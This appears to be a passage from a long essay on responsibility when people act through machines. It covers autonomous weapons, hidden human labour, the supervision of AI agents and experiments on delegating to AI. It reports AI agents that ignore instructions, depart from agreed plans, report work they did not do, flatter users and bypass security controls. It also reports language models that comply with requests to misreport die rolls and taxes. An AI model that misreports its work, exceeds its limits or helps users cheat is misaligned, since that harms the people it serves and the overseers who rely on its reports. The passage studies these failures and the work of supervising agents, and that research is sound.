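Their own account of agency uses the idea of configuration, which holds that capacities to act arise within arrangements of people and things. Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, which reprints a draft of the introduction, shows how they apply this to responsibility. They want to recognise that people and machines act inseparably in modern war, while insisting that law, politics and ethics mark out what the people are responsible for. They model this on feminist work on categories. A feminist can deny that nature fixed the difference between men's and women's roles and still take seriously what that difference has done to people's lives.

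In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman (2015) writes that there is an urgent need to restore human deliberation to matters of life and death, precisely because people's capacities to act are increasingly inseparable from technology.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The case against autonomous weapons does not follow from the theory of agency alone. If capacities to act arise within arrangements of people and machines, they do so whether or not a soldier is at the trigger. Arkin could accept everything that Suchman and Weber write about cybernetics and still argue that the arrangement without a soldier will kill fewer civilians.

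They need two further premises to rule out his reply. The first is the moral and legal premise that a person must be able to answer for each killing. Sparrow's argument about surrendering soldiers supports something close to this. The second is the factual premise that only people can make the judgements the law of war requires. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, told United Nations experts that a system cannot lawfully act autonomously without an adequate grasp of its situation. Suchman (2018) adds that the laws of war presuppose rather than specify the judgement needed to apply them.

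*Wishful Mnemonics* gives reasons for the factual premise. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little to work with. Harpy, an Israeli weapon, looks for radar signals and attacks any that its database does not list as friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a hospital. A computer may be able to calculate which bomb would do the least damage around a target, but somebody still has to decide whether the military advantage is worth any civilian deaths.

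The article's claims were limited to the state of the art in 2013. Machines have since become far better at interpreting images and text, so its evidence is out of date on whether a machine can recognise a hospital. It is less dated on how many deaths an advantage is worth, because people disagree about the right answer and no test could show that a machine had found it.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the theory of agency may then seem unnecessary, since Sparrow reached a similar conclusion without it. The best defence of Suchman and Weber is probably in the words "precisely because". If nature had separated people from machines, we might expect responsibility to stay with people whatever an army built. But if practices create that separation, an army can set up an arrangement in which nobody is in a position to answer for what happens, and others have to deliberately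 prevent it.

The theory also affects where people should deliberate. An officer who approves targets on a screen works with categories and data that other people selected. If deliberation begins with the officer, it is too late to question those selections. Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) therefore proposes extending meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance.

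### The limits of human control

Hälterlein and Weber, in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* (2024), are more doubtful about control. They argue that supporters and critics of autonomous weapons make related mistakes: supporters imagine a machine that acts by itself, quickly and precisely, while critics imagine a person who keeps her autonomy as she supervises it. Hälterlein and Weber think people and learning machines continually adjust to each other, so the capacity to act belongs to the whole assemblage, making it hard to say who was responsible for what. They already see this in the targeted killings of the drone war.

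Hälterlein and Weber's example is the Future Combat Air System, a highly automated European project. They analyse an interface screenshot and its accompanying scenario from the "Ethical AI Demonstrator", which the project's developers produced to show how people would stay in control of the system. They identify three problems. The weapon becomes less effective the more time the operator takes to exercise responsibility. The operator cannot trace how the system reached its recommendation. She is also likely to favour that recommendation anyway, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Hälterlein and Weber conclude that neither effective control nor a clear attribution of responsibility is feasible unless armed forces give up the speed of automation.

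Speed conflicts with control almost as a matter of arithmetic, because an officer with ten seconds per target has less time to think than the welfare clerk. The other problems are questions of fact, which a screenshot can only partly settle. It shows what the designers meant an operator to see, but experiments and records of use are needed to establish whether, and how often, operators defer to the system.

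The idea of an assemblage is a strong objection to the belief that a person at a button is enough, but it does not refute every version of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already apply their conditions to the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations, so they could agree with Hälterlein and Weber that the person at the button is not enough and try to redesign the rest. Hälterlein and Weber would probably answer that no redesign will work while speed is the priority.

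### Whether to defend the human at all

When Suchman and Weber ask for human deliberation, they risk reviving an idea of "the human" that other feminists distrust. Men who wrote about "the human" often had only themselves in mind, and excluded women and colonised people. Atanasoski and Vora are wary of campaigns against killer robots for a related reason. If people treat killing by machine as uniquely inhuman, killing by soldiers can start to look humane, a view that victims of earlier wars may not share.

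In the 1980s, Haraway instead proposed that feminists reclaim the cyborg, a part-human, part-machine figure that was then a hero of military fantasies, to represent close and enabling ties between people and machines. Suchman explains that Haraway also required anyone studying these ties to keep the necessary human labour in sight.

*Beyond the Command* (2021) goes furthest, proposing that social machines, the kind designed to interact with people, be treated as a distinct kind of "other" with agency, and as potential equals of people in relations of power. It criticises roboticists for treating them as tools, companions, animals or slaves. The proposal answers Chasin's worry directly, since nobody can be the master of an equal. But an equal can also be blamed, so the director of the welfare office might welcome the chance to share responsibility with her software, even though it cannot compensate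 the claimant.

The two sides may be closer than they seem. Designers can stop making machines ingratiating and obedient without deciding that the machines are anyone's equals. And people can hold officers responsible for killing without a theory of what makes humans special, because officers can explain themselves, make amends and go to prison.

### Who should answer when many contribute

The political theorist Joan Tronto gives a reason to begin with the people at the top. *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work and receiving the care. Powerful people can leave most of the work to others and then need not notice the hardships involved, which Tronto calls *privileged irresponsibility*. *Caring Democracy* (2013) adds that society gives some people a "pass" out of caring duties because they do something it values more, such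 as earning money or protecting the country.

The welfare director never hears the claimant's phone calls, because a receptionist takes them. The director might say that her job is the budget. Her ignorance would normally count in her favour, but Tronto's idea gives a reason to ask how she came to be ignorant and whether she benefits from it. A survey could show whether directors really know less than receptionists about wrongly stopped payments.

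However, every division of labour lets some people ignore what others do. A surgeon does not think about the hospital's laundry, and this is harmless. Tronto needs a way to tell such ignorance from the objectionable kind. One possible test is whether the people doing the work can make those above them listen, which the receptionist at the welfare office probably cannot do.

Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that nobody in particular seems to have caused. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment when a developer buys the building. Sandy finds an affordable place within reach of her job but cannot pay the three months' rent the landlord wants as a deposit. She and her children face homelessness, although everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and some were kind.

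Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the *liability model*. It involves finding the person whose fault caused a past harm, which does not help Sandy. Under her *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility concerns future action and involves no blame. Young keeps the liability model for cases where somebody did wrong, so a negligent director would still be held responsible under it.

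Because so many people contribute, Young suggests four considerations for deciding who should do what:

- *power* to change the system, which the director and the vendor have;
- *privilege*, or benefiting from it, as the vendor and perhaps taxpayers do;
- *interest* in changing it, which is greatest among the claimants;
- *collective ability*, as when the clerks already have a union that could refuse to clear the list so quickly.

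The third item means that the claimant shares responsibility for reforming the system that took her rent money. Young can reply that this does not blame her, and that reformers who leave claimants out tend to misunderstand the problem. Sharing that responsibility is still a lot to ask of someone who may be about to lose her home.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, made a different objection. She doubted that forward-looking responsibility can be separated from blame for long. Suppose the director learns in January that the software mishandles back pay, and accepts that she should help fix it. If she has done nothing by December, she has failed in her responsibility, and the people who lost their benefits in the meantime have good reason to blame her.

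## Fieldwork on the human labour behind autonomous systems

Feminist critics who compared machines to servants claimed that people still do much of the work out of sight. If so, a system that seems to take over a decision may only be hiding the people who make it. Fieldworkers can test this by watching who does what where the system runs. They also need to check whether the people they find have any authority over what the system decides, because a person can do work it needs without having any. Someone who outlines pedestrians in ten thousand photographs helps a car to recognise them, but has no say in when it brakes. This matters to the question of whether machines take agency, imitate it or redistribute it, since the people who keep a system running may have very little agency in it.

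### First-time users of a photocopier

Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* describes people trying to use a large photocopier for the first time. Users had complained to Xerox's support staff that the machine was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman watched new users in offices for about 20 hours. She was as confused as they were, and decided she needed a video record she could replay.

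For the main study she filmed people using the same copier with an "expert help system", a program that asked what they wanted to copy and then displayed instructions one step at a time. She chose tasks that had given people trouble and left the participants alone with the machine. Some worked in pairs and had to tell each other what they thought was happening, so the recordings captured reasoning that someone working alone would not have said aloud.

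The program depended on sensors in the copier and on what users selected on the screen. It could register that somebody had opened a cover or put paper in a tray. It had no record of what people said or looked at, and it could not detect whether a page was lying on the glass. Suchman arranged her transcripts in columns to compare the users' situation with the machine's. In one case, two people want four copies of a document several pages long:

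| What the users did | What the machine could detect | What the machine did | What the designers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded only the first page | A document in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to press Start | The whole document is loaded |
| Pressed Start | Start selected | Made four copies of that page | The job is complete |
| Asked whether it had made four of the first page | Nothing | Reported that the copies were made | The job is complete |

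The screen showed an instruction to load all the pages, but apparently neither of them consulted it. A colleague standing nearby would have realised from the question that something was wrong, but the machine's reply made everything seem fine.

In other recordings the users knew they had a problem. Several pairs misunderstood an instruction to close the "document cover" and closed the whole unit that contained it. This undid the previous step, so the machine displayed the instruction to open the unit again. They took this for the next step, opened the unit, and were soon back where they had started. One pair got out of this loop by noticing that the instruction used the word "slide", which did not fit what they had been doing, and finding a smaller cover inside.

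Another pair had already made an unbound master copy of a bound document and wanted to print from it, but the machine kept displaying instructions for copying the bound original. They first tried to trick it by opening and closing the unit, hoping it would register the step as done. When that failed, they went back and changed their answer about whether the document was bound.

After repairs like these, the machine could appear to have guided its users, although they had done much of the work of fitting its instructions to their situation. Once, a picture of a part appeared on the screen just as a user began to ask where the part was, but only because the machine had finished setting its controls at that moment.

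The photocopier therefore supports the claim that people's work can go unnoticed when a machine seems to run by itself. But the users had limited authority, because they chose what to copy but could get it only by finding actions that the designers had provided for. Suchman's recordings also don't show how often such misunderstandings happen. She did not try to count them because she thought it too early to decide which categories to count. She also filmed only beginners, whose troubles expose work that experienced users do without noticing.

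### Workers behind a programming interface

In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks such as labelling a picture or copying the text of a receipt. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside, and Amazon advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence". A programmer can send out thousands of tasks with a few lines of code and receive the answers without speaking to the people who supplied them.

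Lilly Irani, who studies the politics of technology, investigated Mechanical Turk partly by trying to change it. She and Six Silberman asked workers what they would want in a bill of rights, and 67 replied. Of these, 35 complained that employers regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Employers could use rejected work without paying for it. Irani and Silberman then built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers review employers, and ran it for years. In *The Cultural Work of Microwork*, Irani argues that hiding workers behind code helps technology companies present themselves as makers of software rather than managers of labour.

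The replies show that the employer's power to reject work mattered to workers, but the 67 respondents chose to answer, so their replies cannot establish what proportion of all workers had these complaints. Maintaining Turkopticon also let Irani see how the dispute developed over time.

For *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri spent five years studying four platforms in India and the United States. They combined interviews of about 200 workers with surveys and platform data. In one of their examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, and the company's software cannot match his new selfie to the photograph on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker on the other side of the world, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man, and the driver can't work that day if she says they don't.

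She makes a real decision, but her authority is narrow. Uber chose the question, the time limit and the consequences. Neither she nor the driver knows who the other is, and she cannot ask him about his beard. If Uber tells him that "the system" suspended him, it hides both her answer and its own rules.

Gray and Suri's interviews also found that workers on these platforms, whom employers tend to picture as isolated, pass on good tasks and help each other with difficult ones. Interviews could not show how common this was, so Gray and Suri, with Ming Yin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, asked more than 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers which other workers they were in contact with. A large share reported no contacts, while the rest formed a well-connected network. The interviews were right about how workers helped each other, but they did not describe the typical worker.

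Much of this work now consists of preparing data to train AI models. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, whose staff label images. They found that clients and managers imposed the categories, and that workers mostly had to use even those they thought made no sense. This challenges a common explanation among researchers, that biased labels come from the labellers' prejudices. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported on the thousands of contractors who rate the answers of Google's AI products, often under tight deadlines. Google replied that the ratings were one of many sources of data and did not directly affect its models, which suggests that it needs the raters' work but gives them no authority over the result.

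### Remote staff for driverless taxis

The remote staff behind a driverless taxi are harder to observe, and most public information about them comes from the companies. In *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021), Suchman says that spending a long time among people gives a researcher an understanding that can't be gained any other way. Video records routine movements that people could not describe to an interviewer, though its narrow frame leaves out context. Both methods require access, and Suchman has not found a way to do such fieldwork on the military. When Microsoft invited her to advise on a headset for soldiers, she learned that she would never have been allowed to speak publicly about the work.

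Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, says a car facing something unusual, such as traffic cones that may or may not close a lane, can send a question and its camera views to a remote agent. The agent answers or suggests a path. Waymo says the agent doesn't steer and that the car's software can reject the advice. In February 2026 a Waymo executive told a Senate committee that some agents work in the Philippines. The company then wrote to Senator Edward Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any one time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

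Figures like this depend a lot on which workers a company counts. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise, then a competitor owned by General Motors, had 1.5 operations workers for every car. Cruise said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. Both ratios could be right, although one is more than 20 times the other, because most of the people who keep a fleet running do jobs other than remote assistance, which may include cleaning the cars, charging them or retrieving them when they stall.

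The remote agent has more authority than a labeller but much less than a driver. If she tells the software that a lane is open, a particular car may drive into it. But the software's designers determine which situations reach her, so a car that misreads a scene with high confidence may never send her a question. To judge how much the agents decide, an outsider would need to know how often they are consulted, how long they have to answer and how often the software overrides them, none of which can be learned from a headcount.

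### Supervising AI agents

People who use AI agents often have to supervise them. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, examines what goes wrong, using 163,487 posts published on eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected, and left out cases in which it lacked the ability. A language model sorted the posts. When two of the researchers checked it on a sample of 95, its labels were right about 95 percent of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures they had found.

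The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The most common complaint, at 15 percent, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Agents also ignored explicit instructions (13 percent), departed from the expected course or an agreed plan (12 percent) and reported work they had not done (10 percent). These are shares of the complaints, and the researchers warn that Reddit posts cannot show how common the failures are. People are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating, and much of the material came from coding forums.

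They therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. The survey first asked users to recall a failure of their own, and only 36 described a specific one. Each user then read short scenarios illustrating five of the study's 23 kinds of failure and said whether anything similar had happened to them. Nobody had recalled excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. An interviewer who relies on what people remember will miss a lot of routine trouble, which is one reason Suchman preferred video.

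Participants generally expected the kinds of failure they considered most serious, such as bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice (the correlation across the 23 kinds was −0.61). This is worrying for anyone who relies on users to catch mistakes, but it rests on participants' opinions. The survey did not test whether they would notice a failure, and they could not report failures they had missed.

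Supervision can take a lot of work. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the task by hand, and now reads every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the failure as only slightly serious and were willing to delegate again. A Reddit user complained that watching an agent took several times as long as doing the job themselves would have. If the vendor then advertises that its agent completed the task by itself, it leaves out all of this work.

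*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that people are losing their part in the process. It is a position paper based on other people's studies. A supervisor needs to pay attention, understand the task and know what the agent has been doing. But agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, and users who get constant requests start approving them out of habit. They also get less practice at the task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

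Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could make this worse by training agents on users' approvals. A tired user's approval looks just like a careful one's, so the training might reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it only as a potential one and have not observed it.

Their evidence on the loss of skill varies in relevance. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, which bears directly on the problem. They also cite measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, a task quite different from supervising an agent. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has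 to authorise. That difference makes supervision harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people won't learn it.

The two concerns are compatible. Someone can do the labour of approving an agent's requests all afternoon without understanding them well enough to know which to refuse. The clerk in the invented welfare office has the same problem with her list. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. An office could use the results to schedule breaks or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, though, that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and a manager could use it to punish people instead.

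### When people do less of each decision

The claim of hidden labour is hard to refute if any human contribution counts. People design and build every thermostat, but nobody would say they decide when the heating comes on in a particular house tonight. To make the claim useful, we have to specify what people contribute while the system is running, and to which decisions. By that standard, the worker who compares Uber selfies is strong evidence and the labeller is much weaker. The labeller made none of the system's later decisions, though her judgement may have affected millions of them very slightly.

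People's share of the work may also be falling. *Babysitting AI Agents* cites an Anthropic analysis in which users handed over a whole task in 27 percent of interactions in January 2025 and 39 percent that August. In the Reddit posts, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of complaints over 18 months, while complaints about wasted time and resources grew. The researchers think agents may have become better at following instructions, so users trust them with larger jobs. Labellers may also have less to do, since Mitchell and colleagues report a shift towards training models on feedback from other models.

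The human share of the work can fall while the total amount of human work grows. Suppose Waymo ran 30,000 cars with 350 remote agents on duty. It would have five times as many agents as in 2026, but each would cover about 86 cars instead of 43. A fieldworker visiting the control room would find it busier, even though a person would be less likely to be involved in any given trip.

However, people can keep authority after they stop reviewing individual actions if they set the terms on which a system acts. In the Reddit researchers' survey, the most common long-term response participants proposed to failures was changing the agent's instructions. Many also proposed restricting the permissions of agents that overstepped their authority. A user who forbids an agent to delete files settles thousands of possible decisions at once, as the welfare director did when she chose her threshold. Labellers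 and remote agents seldom set such terms. To find the people who do, a fieldworker would need access to the meetings where companies write the rules, which is usually harder to get than access to the places where people carry them out.

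## Experiments on people who delegate to a machine

Fieldworkers can seldom observe the people who set a system's goals, but experimenters can put volunteers in a similar position by having them instruct or choose an agent whose decisions affect how much people earn. If people behave more selfishly through a machine, or are punished less for doing so, the director of the hypothetical welfare office may have bought software for a reason she would not tell a committee.

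### Delegating to another person

Many of these experiments use the *dictator game*. One participant, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to share with another, the recipient, who must accept the decision. A dictator who cared only about money would share nothing, so economists take sharing as a sign that she cares about the recipient or about looking fair.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), dictators played repeated rounds in which they either divided money with a recipient themselves or hired an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents divided the money, and in many cases close to nothing. A dictator who kept hiring a stingy agent never had to refuse the recipient herself.

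Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied whom the recipients punish. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and the second player and 1 to each of the two recipients. She could also leave the choice to the second player, who could not refuse. One recipient could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. In a further version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. When the result was unfair, recipients took these amounts on average:

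| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person moved most of the punishment to that person. First players seem to have expected this, since 56 percent of them delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17 percent when they could not. When other participants played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

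However, delegation did not make the outcomes less fair. Under the threat of punishment, about 39 percent of groups ended up with the unfair split when delegation was possible, and 38 percent when it was not. Most second players who had to decide chose the fair split. The dictators in Hamman and colleagues' study could hire their agents, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

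The die is the closest thing to a machine in this experiment. First players who rolled it were blamed less than those who chose the unfair split themselves, who lost 4.64 points in that version, but delegating to a person reduced blame much more. Recipients were still more lenient than implied by Bartling and Fischbacher's proposed measure of responsibility, under which chance bears none and whoever rolls the die is fully responsible for an unfair result.

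### Sharing or handing over a decision

People also behave more selfishly when they share a decision. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had two dictators choose at the same time and carried out the selfish option only if both chose it. Each dictator could therefore tell herself that the other might still prevent it. Kirchkamp and Strobel report in their literature review that 65 percent of these dictators chose the selfish option, compared with 26 percent of those deciding alone.

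Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, replaced one of the two dictators with a computer. Each dictator chose either to take 12 euros and leave the recipient 2, or to take 10 and leave 10. In the computer version, a second person still received a dictator's share, but the computer chose on that person's behalf, following the choices of human dictators in an earlier session. Participants knew this. Before learning the outcome, they rated their responsibility and guilt on a scale from 0 to 100.

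Kirchkamp and Strobel found that few dictators were selfish when they decided alone, and that more were selfish when they shared the decision with a computer. About as many were selfish when they shared it with a person. Ratings of responsibility did not differ between the two kinds of partner either. (An early version of the paper, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the later versions do not.) Sharing a decision with a computer seems to excuse selfishness about as much as sharing it with a person. But this computer copied people's choices and its decisions benefited a person, so participants may have treated it as a stand-in for a person.

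Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to a machine shields people from blame more than delegating to a person does. Their 149 participants at a German university first solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether her own answers or an agent's would determine the pay of another participant, the recipient. For about half, the agent was a fellow participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer drew one puzzle at random, and the recipient earned a bonus if the answer was right. The recipient could also raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 4 euros, depending on whether she had delegated and whether the answer was right.

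Participants were fairly generous even after failures. In the machine group, they gave an average of about 0.85 euros to someone whose own wrong answer had cost another participant the bonus, and 1.30 euros to someone who had delegated to a machine that failed. If delegating made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.041). In the group with human agents, the gap was 0.10 euros and could easily have arisen by chance.

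Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily through machines than through people, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They measured what the affected participants paid rather than what the delegators felt. They also made four comparisons, two for right answers and two for wrong ones, and only one was significant. If delegation never mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. A significant gap in one group and an insignificant gap in the other also do not show that the two gaps differ. Participants did not exploit the advantage either, since the share who delegated to the machine (56 percent) was not significantly different from the share who delegated to a person (46 percent).

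An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Gogoll and Uhl, had a contrasting result. Participants could delegate a decision that affected a third party to a person or to an algorithm that reproduced human behaviour. Only about 27 percent chose the algorithm, according to Kirchkamp and Strobel's review. Impartial observers rewarded those who delegated to a person more than those who delegated to the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

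The experiments measured different things, so their results do not contradict one another outright. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked dictators about their own feelings after a choice between fairness and greed. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, delegators gained nothing from a wrong answer and had at worst misjudged who was better at puzzles. But the results do not establish that machines absorb more blame than people do.

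### Rolling dice through a machine

The largest set of experiments concerns what people ask machines to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) began with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each one, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

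In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Participants instructed the machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, of 801 people, was the same except that participants could decline to delegate. About half did, and the researchers then analysed the choices of those who had delegated. The results of the two studies were very similar:

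| Method | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | Every report matches the roll | about 95% |
| Writing rules | Every rule matches the roll | about 75% |
| Choosing training data | Choosing the honest examples | about 50% |
| Setting a goal | Setting the dial to "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would be less honest when they chose training data or set a goal. They had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote rules, because writing a dishonest rule requires spelling out the lie. Perhaps people find it easier to write a false rule in advance than to see a die roll of one and report it as a six.

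### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by *plausible deniability*, the ability to claim credibly, to others or to oneself, that one did not intend what happened. Many people want the extra money but do not want to think of themselves as cheats. Someone who writes rules has to tell the machine to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the choice of which rolls to inflate to the machine. Dana and colleagues called this kind of leeway "moral wiggle room". People act more selfishly when they can keep the link between their choice and its result uncertain.

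People who delegate to a machine may not really be uncertain about what it will do. When the researchers asked a separate group to predict what a machine trained on each of the three sets of examples would do, the most common answer was right every time. Similarly, a welfare director who tells a vendor to cut spending on benefits by a tenth may expect the system to stop payments to people who are entitled to them, even though she didn't ask for that. If she later says that the system decided, she may be doing what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering.

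The explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not show that it is correct. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Some participants may also have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission to use it. If so, they would not have thought they were cheating and would have had nothing to deny. The researchers got similar results with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels also present profit as a legitimate choice.

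The researchers' classification of honesty is another difficulty. Only one of the dial's seven notches counted as honest, so about 14 percent of people would have passed by setting it at random, which is almost exactly the share that did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half chose maximum profit, so they were clearly not choosing at random. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of categories. The order of the four methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact gap between 50 and 15 percent, since a participant who moved the dial by one notch counted as a partial cheat.

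Nobody in these two studies could delegate to a person, so the studies don't show that machines in particular encourage dishonesty. Delegating to people can provide the same deniability, as when a sales manager sets a target and never asks how her staff met it.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman describe a dictator game with $10 in which participants could involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent did, and they gave the recipient significantly less. People with more concern for others were more likely to involve it, as were people who thought the AI bore more responsibility. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps. Because participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, those who did may already have differed in how much they meant to give. Still, their greater concern for others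 would be expected to make them give more, so the result is at least suggestive. Their summary gives no sample size.

### Agents that refuse and agents that comply

In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in plain language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for written rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human (p = 0.12).

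The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, when the writer wanted full cheating, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. Human agents often reported the true rolls instead, although it cost them money. Giving each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other made no difference.

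This means that cheating can increase even if people's intentions stay the same. Of the 390 writers, 55 (14 percent) asked the machine to cheat fully. At the rates above, about 6 of every 100 writers would ask human agents to cheat fully and have them comply, compared with about 13 for GPT-4. The total would grow further if machines made delegation cheaper and more people used it. However, about three-quarters of the participants said afterwards that they would rather do such a task themselves.

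A fourth study used tax reporting instead of dice rolls. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35 percent of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. Human agents carried out 26 percent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61 percent.

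The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the dice task, Llama complied with 79 percent of requests for full cheating, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude complied with 98 percent. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect except on GPT-4. The most effective measure was adding an explicit ban to the end of the user's message: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". A company would have to write such a ban for every task, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

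The companies that made these four models have since replaced them, so the compliance rates describe products from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might refuse more often or obey a general reminder. Replacing the models does not affect the results for rules, training data and dials, because those studies used simple algorithms and measured what people asked for.

In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Refusals by some agents may therefore offer little lasting protection if people can switch to other agents, as the dictators in Hamman and colleagues' experiment could.

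### From cents to benefits

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice. With larger sums, people might be more honest, because the lie would be more serious, or less honest, because it would pay better. The participants were Americans recruited through an online platform, whereas government officials have colleagues, auditors and newspapers to worry about. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which cheating at dice predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. Those findings support using the task to study petty dishonesty, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who ends a stranger's income or orders an attack.

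Cheating also differs in kind from what happened to the welfare claimant. The participants knew the true number and wanted the machine to report a different one. The director wanted to save money and did not find out what her system would do with back pay, which is closer to negligence than to fraud. Her choice more closely resembles the one in Feier and colleagues' puzzle task, where participants had to judge whether they or an agent would serve another person better. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly themselves, whether the agent was a person or a machine.

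## Experiments on who feels responsible and who is blamed

The director of the invented welfare office chose to delegate, but the clerk works with software that somebody else bought. Köbis and colleagues measured what people ask machines to do, so their results are of little help in understanding someone in her position. Other psychologists have studied how responsible people feel when they work with a machine, and how outsiders divide the blame after a failure. Felt responsibility and blame can differ, since a clerk who feels like a bystander may still be blamed.

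### Measuring the feeling of control

People asked whether they feel in control may give the answer that seems sensible instead of reporting a feeling. Psychologists have therefore looked for indirect measures, and the best known is based on how people perceive time. A participant presses a key, hears a tone shortly afterwards, and estimates when each occurred. As *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* explains, people tend to place the keypress too late and the tone too early, so the gap between them seems shorter than it was. Psychologists call this *intentional binding*, and many treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

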